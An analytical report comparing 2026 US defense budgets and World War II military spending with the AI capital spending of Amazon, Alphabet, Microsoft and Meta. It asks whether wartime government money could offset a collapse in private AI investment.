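# Wartime US Defense Budgets and Private AI Capital Spending Compared

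## The two sums of money and how to compare them

Four American technology companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, plan to spend about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, most of it on data centers and chips for artificial intelligence (AI). The US military's budget for the same year is about $1 trillion. A war with China, most likely over Taiwan, could move the two sums in opposite directions. Companies that lost their chip supply or their investors' confidence would build less, while Congress would probably give the military much more money, as it has in past wars. If private investment in AI did fall, could a larger defense budget make up the loss?

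The answer matters for estimating how soon very capable AI will arrive. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) have made much of their progress by using more computing power, which requires a great deal of money every year. Unless someone else paid, a long interruption in funding would probably delay further progress.

### Would war slow AI or speed it up?

AI forecasters can find reasons for either. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a conflict over the island would almost certainly slow AI by disrupting access to computing power, since the United States relies heavily on Taiwanese chips. A shortage of capital would add to the delay if frightened investors stopped paying for data centers.

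The essayist's main point is that a war between the United States and China could easily start for reasons other than AI, before either government takes artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human mental work) seriously. Most forecasters assume such a war would be about AI. When the essay appeared, traders on the prediction market Manifold put the chance of a Chinese invasion at about 22 percent by the end of 2027 and 37 percent before 2030, and the essayist thought the 2027 figure a bit high. If war started for other reasons, the US government would have no special reason to spend its new money on AI.

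War could instead bring in state money and speed up AI. The usual precedent is the Manhattan Project, the secret program that built the atomic bomb during World War II. The essayist describes a similar possibility, called "securitization," in which American or Chinese leaders grasp the importance of AGI during a conflict and start secret Manhattan Projects of their own. But the same scenario includes attacks on chip factories and data centers, and the essayist adds that enough mutual sabotage could delay AGI significantly. War could therefore bring both state money and delay. The essayist calls these thoughts mostly speculation, asks for better modeling, and gives no dollar figures.

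### How defense money moves

The national defense budget is all federal money for defense. The vast majority goes to the Department of Defense (the Pentagon), and the rest pays for nuclear weapons work at the Department of Energy and some smaller items. Since September 2025, the Department of Defense has also used the name Department of War, a "secondary" designation under an executive order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026). Federal fiscal years run from October 1 to September 30 and are named for the year in which they end, so fiscal 2026 ended on September 30, 2026.

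Most defense money comes through yearly appropriation acts. To pay for a war, Congress often adds a supplemental, an extra appropriation outside the regular budget. According to the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget's *Defense Funding Put in Context*, Congress has passed five supplementals for the war in Ukraine since 2022, totaling $188 billion, about half meant for the US military. In 2025 Congress also put a large sum for defense into a reconciliation act, a type of budget law that the Senate can pass by simple majority.

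An appropriation gives the Pentagon budget authority, which is legal permission to commit money. Officials then commit it, mostly by signing contracts and employing people, and the Treasury pays the bills as they fall due. These payments are called outlays. The whole process takes weeks for a soldier's wages and years for a submarine.

The lag can last years. As part of a $1.5 trillion defense request for fiscal 2027, the White House asked for $350 billion in one-time money, mainly for the arms industry and new technology. The Congressional Budget Office's *An Analysis of Spending Proposals in the President's 2027 Budget* (2026) estimates that, if Congress agreed, only $15 billion of this would be spent in the first year, followed by $102 billion in the second and $113 billion in the third. That is 4 percent of the $350 billion after one year and about two-thirds after three.

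Experience with the 2025 reconciliation money supports this. Almost a year after the act passed, the Pentagon had committed only half of the money, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget infers that much or most of it remained unspent, because military spending since July 2025 was only about $25 billion, or 3 percent, higher than in the same period a year earlier. The Pentagon can keep paying it out through fiscal 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service.

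Regular appropriations move faster than this, as the Senate committee stresses, and officials in a real war would hurry. Even so, the headline figure of a war budget will overstate what the government spends in the first year. Companies report capital spending as they make it, so outlays are the closer counterpart. Comparing a year's budget authority with a year's corporate investment makes government spending look larger than it is.

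### What compares with capital spending

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets. For the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud computing businesses or data center fleets, that means buildings, servers, chips and power equipment. It excludes most spending on researchers' salaries and electricity. The $740 billion covers Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, though some counts add Oracle. Free cash flow is the cash from a company's operations that remains after capex. Once it turns negative, the company has to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. A war could therefore hurt AI investment through companies' finances, even if it damaged no data centers.

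A defense budget is a much broader thing, closer to everything a company spends in a year, payroll included. The Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) gives this breakdown of the Pentagon's money for fiscal 2026:

| Account | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Operation and maintenance | 354.8 | 35% |
| Procurement | 219.2 | 22% |
| Research, development, test and evaluation | 209.4 | 21% |
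| Military personnel | 196.9 | 20% |
| Construction, housing and revolving funds | 28.8 | 3% |
| Total | 1,009.1 | 100% |

(Rounded shares add up to slightly more than 100 percent.)

More than half of the Pentagon budget pays for people, operations and upkeep, which are not comparable to building data centers. It is fairer to compare capex with the $428.6 billion for procurement, which buys weapons and equipment, and research and development. The four companies' planned capex is about three-quarters of the whole Pentagon budget, but 1.7 times the total for those two accounts.

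The $428.6 billion in the two accounts is still only loosely comparable to corporate capex. The research account pays many engineers' salaries, which a company would not count as capex. Procurement buys missiles, which the military fires once, whereas a server runs for years. Military construction, at about $23 billion, is as close to corporate capex as anything in the budget, but the $428.6 billion excludes it. Most of the money in both accounts buys ships, aircraft, munitions and similar items, and little of it goes to computing.

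For a war, where additional money goes matters more than where the average dollar goes. In fiscal 2026, procurement and research took 36 percent of the Pentagon's regular funding but 80 percent of the reconciliation money that Congress added. The fiscal 2027 request would raise the two accounts to about $757 billion, based on Congressional Research Service figures. When the regular budget already covers the payroll, a large addition can go mostly to hardware. A shooting war would also require more soldiers, fuel and repairs, so 80 percent probably overstates the share of a wartime surge that would go to procurement and research, though 36 percent may well understate it.

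### The 2026 baselines

Every comparison below uses a defense baseline of about $1.0 trillion. This is the Pentagon's budget authority for fiscal 2026, $1,009.1 billion, of which $857.6 billion is regular funding and $151.5 billion is reconciliation money. The Congressional Budget Office puts regular funding for all national defense at $903 billion, about $45 billion above the Pentagon's share, and the reconciliation money brings that total to roughly $1.05 trillion. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget describes the $1.5 trillion request as a 42 percent increase over this year's total, which implies about the same figure.

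Other published numbers for the same year are lower. The Congressional Budget Office assigns the reconciliation money to 2025, when Congress passed it, and so shows only the $903 billion for 2026. The office's *By the Numbers* (2026), a February projection, puts regular defense outlays for fiscal 2026 lower still, at $885 billion, or 2.8 percent of gross domestic product (GDP).

The $1.0 trillion also slightly overstates normal peacetime spending because it includes reconciliation money, a one-time sum that the Pentagon can use over several years. The Government Affairs Institute, in *Proposed Defense Spending*, therefore hesitates to call this a true trillion-dollar annual budget. Congress has not settled the newer fiscal 2027 figure. Lawmakers face a December 11 deadline to fund the government, according to *Budget Deficit Tops $400 Billion in First Month of New Fiscal Year* (Rainey, 2026).

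This report uses $33 trillion as the baseline for the size of the US economy. The Senate Appropriations Committee puts its recommended $1,072.7 billion for fiscal 2027 at 3.22 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of $33.3 trillion. The Congressional Budget Office projects federal debt of $34,005 billion that year, or 102.1 percent of GDP, which implies the same GDP.

US GDP is probably already about $33 trillion a year. It was running at an annual rate of $31.1 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Sum of Pieces, Transactions* (2026). GDP before adjustment for inflation grew at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). A full year of growth at about that pace would have raised GDP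 from $31.1 trillion to $33.0 trillion.

On these baselines, one percent of GDP is $330 billion. The Pentagon's budget is about 3.1 percent of GDP and the four companies' capital spending is about 2.2 percent.

### Three ways to scale a past war budget

A war budget from the 1940s or 1950s means little today unless it is converted from the dollars of its time. The three common ways to convert it can give very different answers.

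The simplest method is to adjust for inflation by multiplying the old budget by the ratio of today's prices to prices then. Share-of-GDP scaling applies the old budget's share of GDP to today's GDP. Multiple scaling divides the war budget by the budget that preceded it, then multiplies today's budget by the result.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States once had an economy of $400 billion and a defense budget of $20 billion. A war then raised the budget to $60 billion. Prices have since risen tenfold.

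| Method | Calculation | War budget in today's terms | Compared with today's $1.0 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-adjusted dollars | $60 billion × 10 | $0.6 trillion | $0.4 trillion lower |
| Multiple scaling | $1.0 trillion × 3 | $3.0 trillion | $2.0 trillion higher |
| Share-of-GDP scaling | $33 trillion × 15% | $4.95 trillion | $3.95 trillion higher |

The largest answer is more than eight times the smallest, and all three come from the same war.

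Adjusting for inflation makes a war that tripled the defense budget look smaller than peacetime spending today. The arithmetic is correct, but the method ignores the growth of the economy, which in this example has grown more than eightfold after inflation. It assumes that a war takes a fixed quantity of goods and labor, however rich the country has become. One could instead adjust only the wartime increase of $40 billion and add the resulting $400 billion to today's budget, for a total of $1.4 trillion. That is more sensible, but it still ignores economic growth.

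Scaling by share of GDP assumes that voters would again accept similar taxes, borrowing and limits on civilian consumption, and that the economy could again redirect the same fraction of its workers and factories. Neither is certain. A country with idle factories and high unemployment can redirect workers and plants far more easily than one already at full capacity.

Multiple scaling assumes instead that a surge grows out of the contracting offices, suppliers and trained people already in place. The result is very sensitive to the starting point. If the prewar budget in the example had been $5 billion instead of $20 billion, the same $60 billion war budget would be a twelvefold increase. Applied to today's $1 trillion budget, that gives $12 trillion, over a third of the American economy. A country that was nearly disarmed before a war will produce a very large multiple, which is of limited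 use for predicting what a country already spending $1 trillion would do.

The two methods agree only when defense took the same share of the economy before the war as it does today. In the example, defense took 5 percent before the war and takes about 3 percent today, so share-of-GDP scaling gives the higher answer. If the prewar share were lower than today's, the multiple would give the higher answer.

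The Senate Appropriations Committee presents its fiscal 2027 recommendation as the largest annual discretionary investment in defense in US history, adjusted for inflation. In the same sentence, it complains that the recommendation is substantially below the Cold War average as a percentage of GDP. Both statements can be true, so a writer can make the budget look large or small by choosing between them.

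Share-of-GDP scaling is the most useful of the three for a comparison with AI investment, because it measures each sum against the economy that has to supply it. The multiple of the prewar budget is a useful check unless that budget was unusually small. Inflation-adjusted dollars work well for comparing what two budgets could buy, but they are a poor guide to what a much richer country could spend on its next war.

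## Private spending on AI data centers and chips, 2025 to 2027

Amazon, Alphabet (the parent of Google), Microsoft and Meta updated their capital spending plans for calendar 2026 when they reported third-quarter results in October. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the combined total at $720 billion to $740 billion, an increase of 75 to 80 percent from about $410 billion in 2025.

| Company (billions of dollars) | Spent in 2025 | Plan for 2026, early in the year | Plan for 2026, October |
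|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 91 | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | about 120 | 140 or more | 170 |
| Meta | about 70 | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Total | about 410 | 640 or more | 720–740 |

The 2026 plans come from Fitzgerald, who estimated Microsoft's early figure. For 2025, Amazon's figure comes from D'Innocenzio (2026), *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, and Alphabet's from Rallies, *Alphabet Forecasts 97% CapEx Surge to $175–185B for AI Buildout, Shares Fall*. Meta's 2025 figure is approximate because it is inferred from Gerut (2026), *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, which reports that analysts expected about $140 billion for 2026, almost double the year before. Microsoft's 2025 figure is what remains of the $410 billion after subtracting the other three.

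The companies raised their spending plans by $80 billion to $100 billion even in a year of war with Iran. They had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September, so they would have to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the last quarter to meet those plans, about as much as in the third. Alphabet has $63 billion to $73 billion left to spend. Meta would need a sharper increase, from $34.9 billion in the third quarter to at least $49 billion in the fourth.

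Slow construction could still keep the total below $740 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*).

### Why published totals differ

Other estimates for 2026 are as high as $957 billion. They differ mostly because forecasters count different companies and treat leases differently.

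A finance lease is a long-term rental that accountants treat much like a purchase. Microsoft counts these leases as capital spending, so it reported $45.2 billion for the third quarter, while its cash payments were $39.4 billion, according to 罗 (2026), in *Alphabet盘后跌超9% ，三季度营收利润不及预期*. Meta (2026) counts the principal it pays on such leases as capital spending.

Annual totals differ widely between measures of capital spending. In July, the data company FactSet (2026) expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to spend more than $690 billion in cash in their 2026 fiscal years. The companies' guidance for calendar 2026, which included finance leases and customers' prepayments, came to almost $800 billion. Morgan Stanley's figure of $805 billion for five companies is close to the guidance total.

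The highest totals come from TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm that counts four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) along with the five American ones. In May, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) estimated about $830 billion for all nine. By August the estimate was $886.7 billion, nearly 90 percent of it from the American companies, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). In October TrendForce raised it to $957 billion, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

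If the Chinese share of TrendForce's $957 billion total has stayed a little above 10 percent, the four Chinese companies account for about $100 billion and the five American companies for about $860 billion. The American figure is $120 billion more than the $740 billion planned by the four American companies other than Oracle. The difference covers Oracle and anything TrendForce adds to the companies' own plans. The more useful totals for comparison with the American defense budget are $740 billion for four companies and about $800 billion for five, because they exclude the Chinese companies.

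### Forecasts for 2027

The companies have given few figures for their 2027 spending. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Gerut (2026), in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, puts Alphabet's expected spending at $300 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies' combined spending will probably reach $1 trillion.

Most other forecasts are higher, partly because they cover more companies. Strategists at the bank Goldman Sachs expect the five largest American hyperscalers to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027, against a Wall Street consensus of $1.1 trillion, according to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026). The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings covers six companies in its forecast, *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026). Gibson (2026)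 lists them in *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027*. A chart by the asset manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and roughly the same each year until 2030.

| Forecast | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | about $1.0 trillion |
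| Vanguard | Hyperscalers, not listed | $777 billion | about $1.1 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, via الاقتصادية | Five largest American hyperscalers | – | $1.2 trillion |
| S&P Global Ratings | The first four, Oracle, SpaceX | – | over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce, via Telecompaper | The first four, Oracle, four Chinese companies | $957 billion | over $1.5 trillion |

These forecasts depend partly on company guidance, and FactSet observes that analysts have repeatedly raised their estimates in line with it. DRAMeXchange reported TrendForce's 2027 forecast as about $1.3 trillion, and TrendForce later raised it to $1.5 trillion. If the companies changed their plans, the forecasts would probably fall just as quickly. Some of the growth also reflects higher component costs rather than more computing. In May, TrendForce attributed about $25 billion of Microsoft's planned spending to these costs.

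Whether this spending exceeds the US defense budget in 2027 depends mostly on how much Congress approves. Spending of $1 trillion by the four companies would fall just short of the Senate Appropriations Committee's figure of $1,072.7 billion, while spending by the five companies in Goldman's forecast would exceed it. If Congress approved the full $1.5 trillion request, only TrendForce's total, which includes Chinese companies, would match it.

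The four companies are closer to passing defense spending when it is measured by outlays. They spent at an annual rate of about $840 billion in the third quarter, and their plans imply a rate of $820 billion to $900 billion in the fourth. The Congressional Budget Office put regular defense outlays at $885 billion for fiscal 2026, so the companies could pass them around the turn of the year. Apollo's older *How Much Is $646 Billion?* compared a 2026 capex forecast of $646 billion with 2025 defense spending of $917 billion, a ratio of about 70 percent.

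The four companies' 2.2 percent of GDP is part of a steep rise. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, puts hyperscaler capex at 0.3 percent of GDP in 2019 and 1.4 percent in 2025, and reports a consensus forecast of 3.1 percent for 2027. By comparison, investment in telecommunications peaked at 1.2 percent in 2000, just before that boom collapsed, and investment in housing reached 6.6 percent in 2005.

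### What the money buys

The companies do not separate AI from the rest of their capital spending. D'Innocenzio notes that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division, accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65 percent, of its $78.7 billion in third-quarter spending. If that share held all year, about $77 billion would go to other parts of Amazon, leaving about $660 billion of the four companies' total.

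That probably overstates AI spending, since some of the money pays for ordinary cloud computing, but most of the recent growth comes from AI. Amazon (2026) attributes a $94.8 billion rise in its yearly purchases of property and equipment primarily to AI. Alphabet's chief financial officer said in February that most of the company's capital spending would go to computing for Google DeepMind, its AI lab, and to meeting demand from cloud customers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

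Chips and servers take the largest share of capex. FactSet expects processors and servers to make up about 60 percent of capex in 2026, up from about 43 percent in 2022. Alphabet spent about 65 percent of its infrastructure money on servers and networking equipment in the third quarter. At Microsoft, about three-quarters of capex went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). If the four companies put 60 to 65 percent of their capex into this equipment in 2026, they would spend roughly $440 billion to $480 billion on it.

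A war over Taiwan would disrupt this equipment spending first. Servers already in place would keep working for some years. Alphabet estimates a useful life of six years for its servers and seven to 40 years for its data centers. A halt in chip deliveries would therefore stop growth in computing power well before it reduced the amount available.

The capex plans include spending outside the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, from a research group that tracks AI computing, puts investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking in the United States at 1.4 percent of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent. The 1.4 percent equals about $450 billion a year. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies were then spending about $530 billion a year worldwide, so at most about 85 percent of their spending could have gone to computing projects in the United States.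 The real share was probably lower, because the $450 billion includes other companies' projects. The limit is rough because national statistics and company accounts can record the same purchase at different times.

### How much serves frontier AI

The leading AI developers use a minority of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts the 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity in the data centers that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used at the end of 2025 into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. The worldwide total was probably equivalent to 12 million to 16 million H100s, so OpenAI's share was 10 to 15 percent.

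Adding Anthropic (the developer of Claude) and xAI (now part of SpaceX) raises the share to 20 to 30 percent. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's AI computing power, but their frontier laboratories may use only half of that. The five developers therefore probably used less than half of the world's total. Much of the rest runs recommendation systems, cloud customers' programs and models from smaller developers.

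Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative. They also include computing used to answer users' questions, so research and training account for an even smaller share. If the same proportion applied to new spending, frontier developers would account for less than $370 billion of the $740 billion.

Frontier AI companies' share of the world's computing power is probably rising. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, triple its 2025 spending. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's computing power, and their share grows by a third each year. It reaches 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent within five. A war in 2030 could therefore threaten a much larger frontier investment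 than a war today, even if total capital spending stayed flat.

### From cash flow to borrowing

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for their data centers almost entirely from operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. Epoch AI fitted growth trends to the accounts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Operating cash flow grew by about 23 percent a year, while capital spending paid in cash grew by about 70 percent a year.

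Capex grew 70% a year and cash flow grew 23%, so the ratio of capex to cash flow rose about 38% a year, a rate that doubles it in a little over two years. The two trend lines cross around the third quarter of 2026, which implies that capex was only about half of cash flow in the third quarter of 2024.

The crossing date depends on the method. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier can move it anywhere from the second quarter to the fourth, and adjusting for seasonal sales delays it by about a quarter. Epoch AI did not model how much new income the data centers would bring in.

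Company accounts since then support the estimate. Advisor Perspectives reports that the five companies' capex had begun to exceed their operating cash flow by the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Microsoft's was about $18.6 billion, and Hood expects it to stay positive through fiscal 2027.

Epoch AI's trends suggested that free cash flow would turn negative in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but it did so sooner at both companies. Other costs contributed, as Alphabet paid a European Commission fine and bought inventory for chip systems it plans to sell, and Meta recorded a $10 billion legal settlement. Over the twelve months to September, the four companies still had a combined free cash flow of $62.4 billion, down from $209.1 billion a year earlier.

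The five companies have covered much of the shortfall by issuing bonds. According to FactSet, their new debt rose from 9 percent of capex in fiscal 2024 to 32 percent in the twelve months to mid-2026. Advisor Perspectives counts $136 billion of debt issued in 2025 and nearly $200 billion in the first half of 2026. The companies also cut share buybacks from a peak of $50 billion in the last quarter of 2021 to $5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

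The companies have begun to sell shares too. Alphabet announced an $84.75 billion sale in June, although FactSet notes that about $40 billion of it is mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards. Meta plans to raise cash with a new class of non-voting stock, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026).

Spending is harder to see when hyperscalers lease data centers. Another company builds the data center, often with money from private lenders, and the hyperscaler commits to renting it for many years. Meta, for example, will invest 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost of projects in Louisiana and Texas, then lease the buildings starting in 2028 and 2029. FactSet estimates that the five companies have about $820 billion in lease commitments that do not yet appear as liabilities on their balance sheets.

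### Long-term commitments

That $820 billion is not one year's spending, and neither are the other very large sums in company filings. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not started. The total of $1.08 trillion is more than five times Alphabet's planned capex for 2026. The payments extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), and some are for energy and inventory, which are not capex.

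These commitments resemble budget authority in the defense budget. Adding them to capex would count the same data centers twice, as would adding the payments AI developers have promised their cloud providers. Anthropic, for example, has committed to spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft between November 2026 and May 2033, whether or not it uses the computing power. That minimum averages less than $7 billion a year, and it helps pay for servers that Microsoft already counts in its capex.

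Long contracts make a sudden stop in spending less likely, since a company that cancels may still have to pay. But this depends on the customer being able to pay. FactSet identifies the hyperscalers' dependence on OpenAI and Anthropic as a weakness. Both developers plan to sell shares to the public, and a market collapse that blocked those sales could leave them less able to pay.

### Exposure to a financial shock

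In 2024, most of the hyperscalers' construction money came from their own operations, so it would still have been available if the stock or bond market had fallen. Their expansion now depends on lenders and shareholders, who could withdraw in a crisis or demand much higher returns.

Investors are already nervous. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after its October results, erasing $500 billion of market value, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). Oracle, the weakest borrower of the five, was downgraded one notch in July and is now rated one notch above speculative grade. When it told investors in October that its capex would fall in fiscal 2029 and that it would limit new financing, its shares rose by as much as 13 percent.

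All five companies are profitable, and four of them have total debt of about one year's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, or less. Amazon's operating cash flow grew by 29 percent to $168.3 billion over the past year. Epoch AI argued in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier computing. Together, the four largest companies could have covered the past year's cash capital spending without outside money, though Amazon could not have covered its own. An increase to $1 trillion in 2027 would be much harder to fund that way.

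A financial shock alone would therefore be more likely to stop the growth in capex than to stop construction altogether. A war that also cut advertising, retail and cloud revenue would do more damage. Slok warns that if demand for AI disappoints, capex could shrink about as fast as it has grown, by roughly 0.85 percent of GDP a year. In a $33 trillion economy, that is about $280 billion a year.

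## World War II: the largest American war budget

The United States spent a larger share of its economy on World War II than on any other war. Defense spending was a smaller share of GDP in 1940 than it is today. By 1944 it was more than a third, and the government had become the main investor in American industry.

### Defense spending year by year

Federal fiscal years then ran from July 1 to June 30, so fiscal 1942 began five months before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor and the United States entered the war in December 1941. The dollar figures below come from the Census Bureau's *Federal Government—Outlays and Debt* (2003), and the shares of GDP come from *Federal receipts, outlays, surplus or deficit, and debt*, a table of Treasury and White House budget data. The last column multiplies each year's share by today's GDP of $33 trillion.

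| Fiscal year | Defense outlays (billions of dollars) | Share of federal outlays | Share of GDP | Same share today (trillions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7 | 18% | 1.7% | 0.6 |
| 1941 | 6.4 | 47% | 5.6% | 1.8 |
| 1942 | 25.7 | 73% | 17.8% | 5.9 |
| 1943 | 66.7 | 85% | 37.0% | 12.2 |
| 1944 | 79.1 | 87% | 37.9% | 12.5 |
| 1945 | 83.0 | 89% | 37.5% | 12.4 |
| 1946 | 42.7 | 77% | 19.2% | 6.3 |

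Defense spending rose fiftyfold in five years. It peaked in dollars in fiscal 1945, but it had peaked as a share of GDP a year earlier because GDP was also growing. The largest annual increase, $41 billion, came in fiscal 1943, the first full fiscal year after the US entered the war. By fiscal 1948, defense spending had fallen below 4 percent of GDP.

The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) puts the peak higher, with defense taking more than 40 percent of GDP in both 1943 and 1944. Its series covers calendar years and probably follows the national accounts, which record defense spending differently from the Treasury's payments. Revisions to GDP also change the result. One edition of the federal budget's *Historical Tables* used GDP figures about 2.5 to 4 percent below newly revised ones, enough to move a share of 38 percent by 1 to 1.5 points. "About 40 percent"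 fairly describes the peak on any of these measures.

Much of the money bought equipment. Defense spending on physical capital, including weapons, was 30.4 percent of GDP in fiscal 1943, according to The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001's *Major Public Physical Capital Investment Outlays in Percentage Terms*. That was about four-fifths of defense outlays. The national accounts give a lower figure, probably because they count ammunition and other supplies as consumption. In those accounts, defense investment was $38.1 billion in calendar 1943, according to DBnomics' *National defense*, or about half of outlays at the time. Both shares are well above the 36 percent of the Pentagon's regular funding that now goes to procurement and research.

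### The peak in today's economy

The official figure for peak US defense spending in World War II is 37.9 percent of GDP. The same share of today's GDP would be $12.5 trillion a year, and 40 percent would be $13.2 trillion. A World War II budget today would therefore be about $13 trillion a year, $12 trillion more than the present $1 trillion.

The total is almost 18 times the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to invest in 2026. If a war wiped out all of that investment, only about 6 percent of the budget increase would have to go to AI to make up the loss (the replacement share).

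Even before Pearl Harbor, defense spending rose by 3.9 percent of GDP between fiscal 1940 and fiscal 1941. An increase of the same share of GDP today would be about $1.3 trillion, well above the four companies' capital spending.

The other two scaling methods give extreme results here. Multiplying today's budget by fifty gives $50 trillion, about one and a half times what the entire economy produces in a year. Adjusted only for inflation, defense spending from 1940 to 1945 averaged about $850 billion a year in 2019 dollars, based on the St. Louis Fed's total of a little over $5 trillion.

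### Why private investment fell

Gross private domestic investment, which covers business buildings and equipment, new homes and changes in inventories, collapsed as the military buildup accelerated. The current-dollar figures below come from DBnomics' *Gross private domestic investment* and its defense series, and the inflation-adjusted figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Gross Private Domestic Investment*.

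| Calendar year | Private investment (billions of dollars) | Private investment (billions of 2017 dollars) | Government defense investment (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 14.6 | 146.3 | 0.8 |
| 1941 | 19.4 | 179.1 | 7.4 |
| 1942 | 11.8 | 99.7 | 26.4 |
| 1943 | 7.4 | 62.2 | 38.1 |
| 1944 | 9.2 | 74.3 | 36.8 |

Private investment, adjusted for inflation, fell by 65 percent between 1941 and 1943. Its share of GDP fell from 15 percent in 1941 to 7.1 percent in 1942, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. About a third of the drop in 1942 came from inventories. The rest came from fixed investment, which fell from $15.0 billion to $9.9 billion, according to the bureau's *Gross private domestic investment*.

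Companies and households invested less than depreciation in every year from 1942 to 1945, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real net private domestic investment (chain-type quantity index)*. Private and public investment combined, after subtracting depreciation, still rose from $18.1 billion in 1941 to $29.3 billion in 1943, according to the Bureau's *Net domestic investment*. But warships and bombers account for much of that increase, so the country's capacity to produce other things grew far less.

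The government deliberately caused most of the fall because it wanted the materials. According to Field's *World War II and the Growth of U.S. Potential Output* (2018), carmakers used 18 percent of the country's steel and 80 percent of its rubber in 1939. They resisted cutbacks through most of 1941. After Pearl Harbor, the government halted sales of new cars and trucks on January 1, 1942, and production on February 22. Manufacturers sent half-finished parts and many specialized tools to be melted down. Production of refrigerators and washing machines also stopped.

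Private housing starts outside farms fell from 533,200 in 1941 to 114,600 in 1944. Wartime rules limited new residential building to $200 per home and $1,000 per farm building, according to a history on the Albion Alumni website, and most commercial buildings, highways and utilities had to wait until after the war.

In the 1940s, officials chose which private projects to stop and already had a use for the steel and labor they freed. In a war over Taiwan, AI companies would cut their spending whether or not the government wanted them to. Halting data center construction would free electricians and power equipment for other work but would not supply the missing chips.

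### The Defense Plant Corporation

The war effort required new factories as well as converted ones. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to build 50,000 aircraft a year. American companies had built only about 30,000 planes of all kinds between the Wright brothers' first flight and 1939. Manufacturers feared that military orders would end long before they had paid for new plants.

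The aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright turned down even a very generous government loan, according to American Affairs' *When the Government Owned Factories* (2026). The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a government bank founded during the Depression, offered to lend the company the full cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati at 3 percent interest. Curtiss-Wright would repay the loan only through an $800 charge on each engine it sold to the military, and it would own the plant afterward. A legal cap on profits made the deal less attractive, because the repayments would have inflated the company's apparent profit margin.

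Clifford Durr, the RFC's general counsel, thought that if the government paid for a factory, it should own it. The RFC created the Defense Plant Corporation in August 1940 to put his idea into practice. A typical project went like this:

1. A military department or another war agency asked the corporation to finance a factory.
2. The corporation paid for the land, buildings and machinery, and kept ownership of them.
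3. A private company leased the factory and ran it.
4. After the war, the company could buy the factory. Otherwise the government could sell it to someone else.

The government bore the risk that the factory would be worthless in peacetime, while the company bore the risk of running it badly.

The arrangement also let the military start building before Congress had appropriated the full cost. In about 70 percent of cases, the agency that wanted the plant repaid a fixed percentage at once and promised to pay the rest if Congress provided the money, according to Henderson's *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1946). These "take-out agreements" made an agency's money go up to 2.5 times as far as it would have if the agency had built the plants itself.

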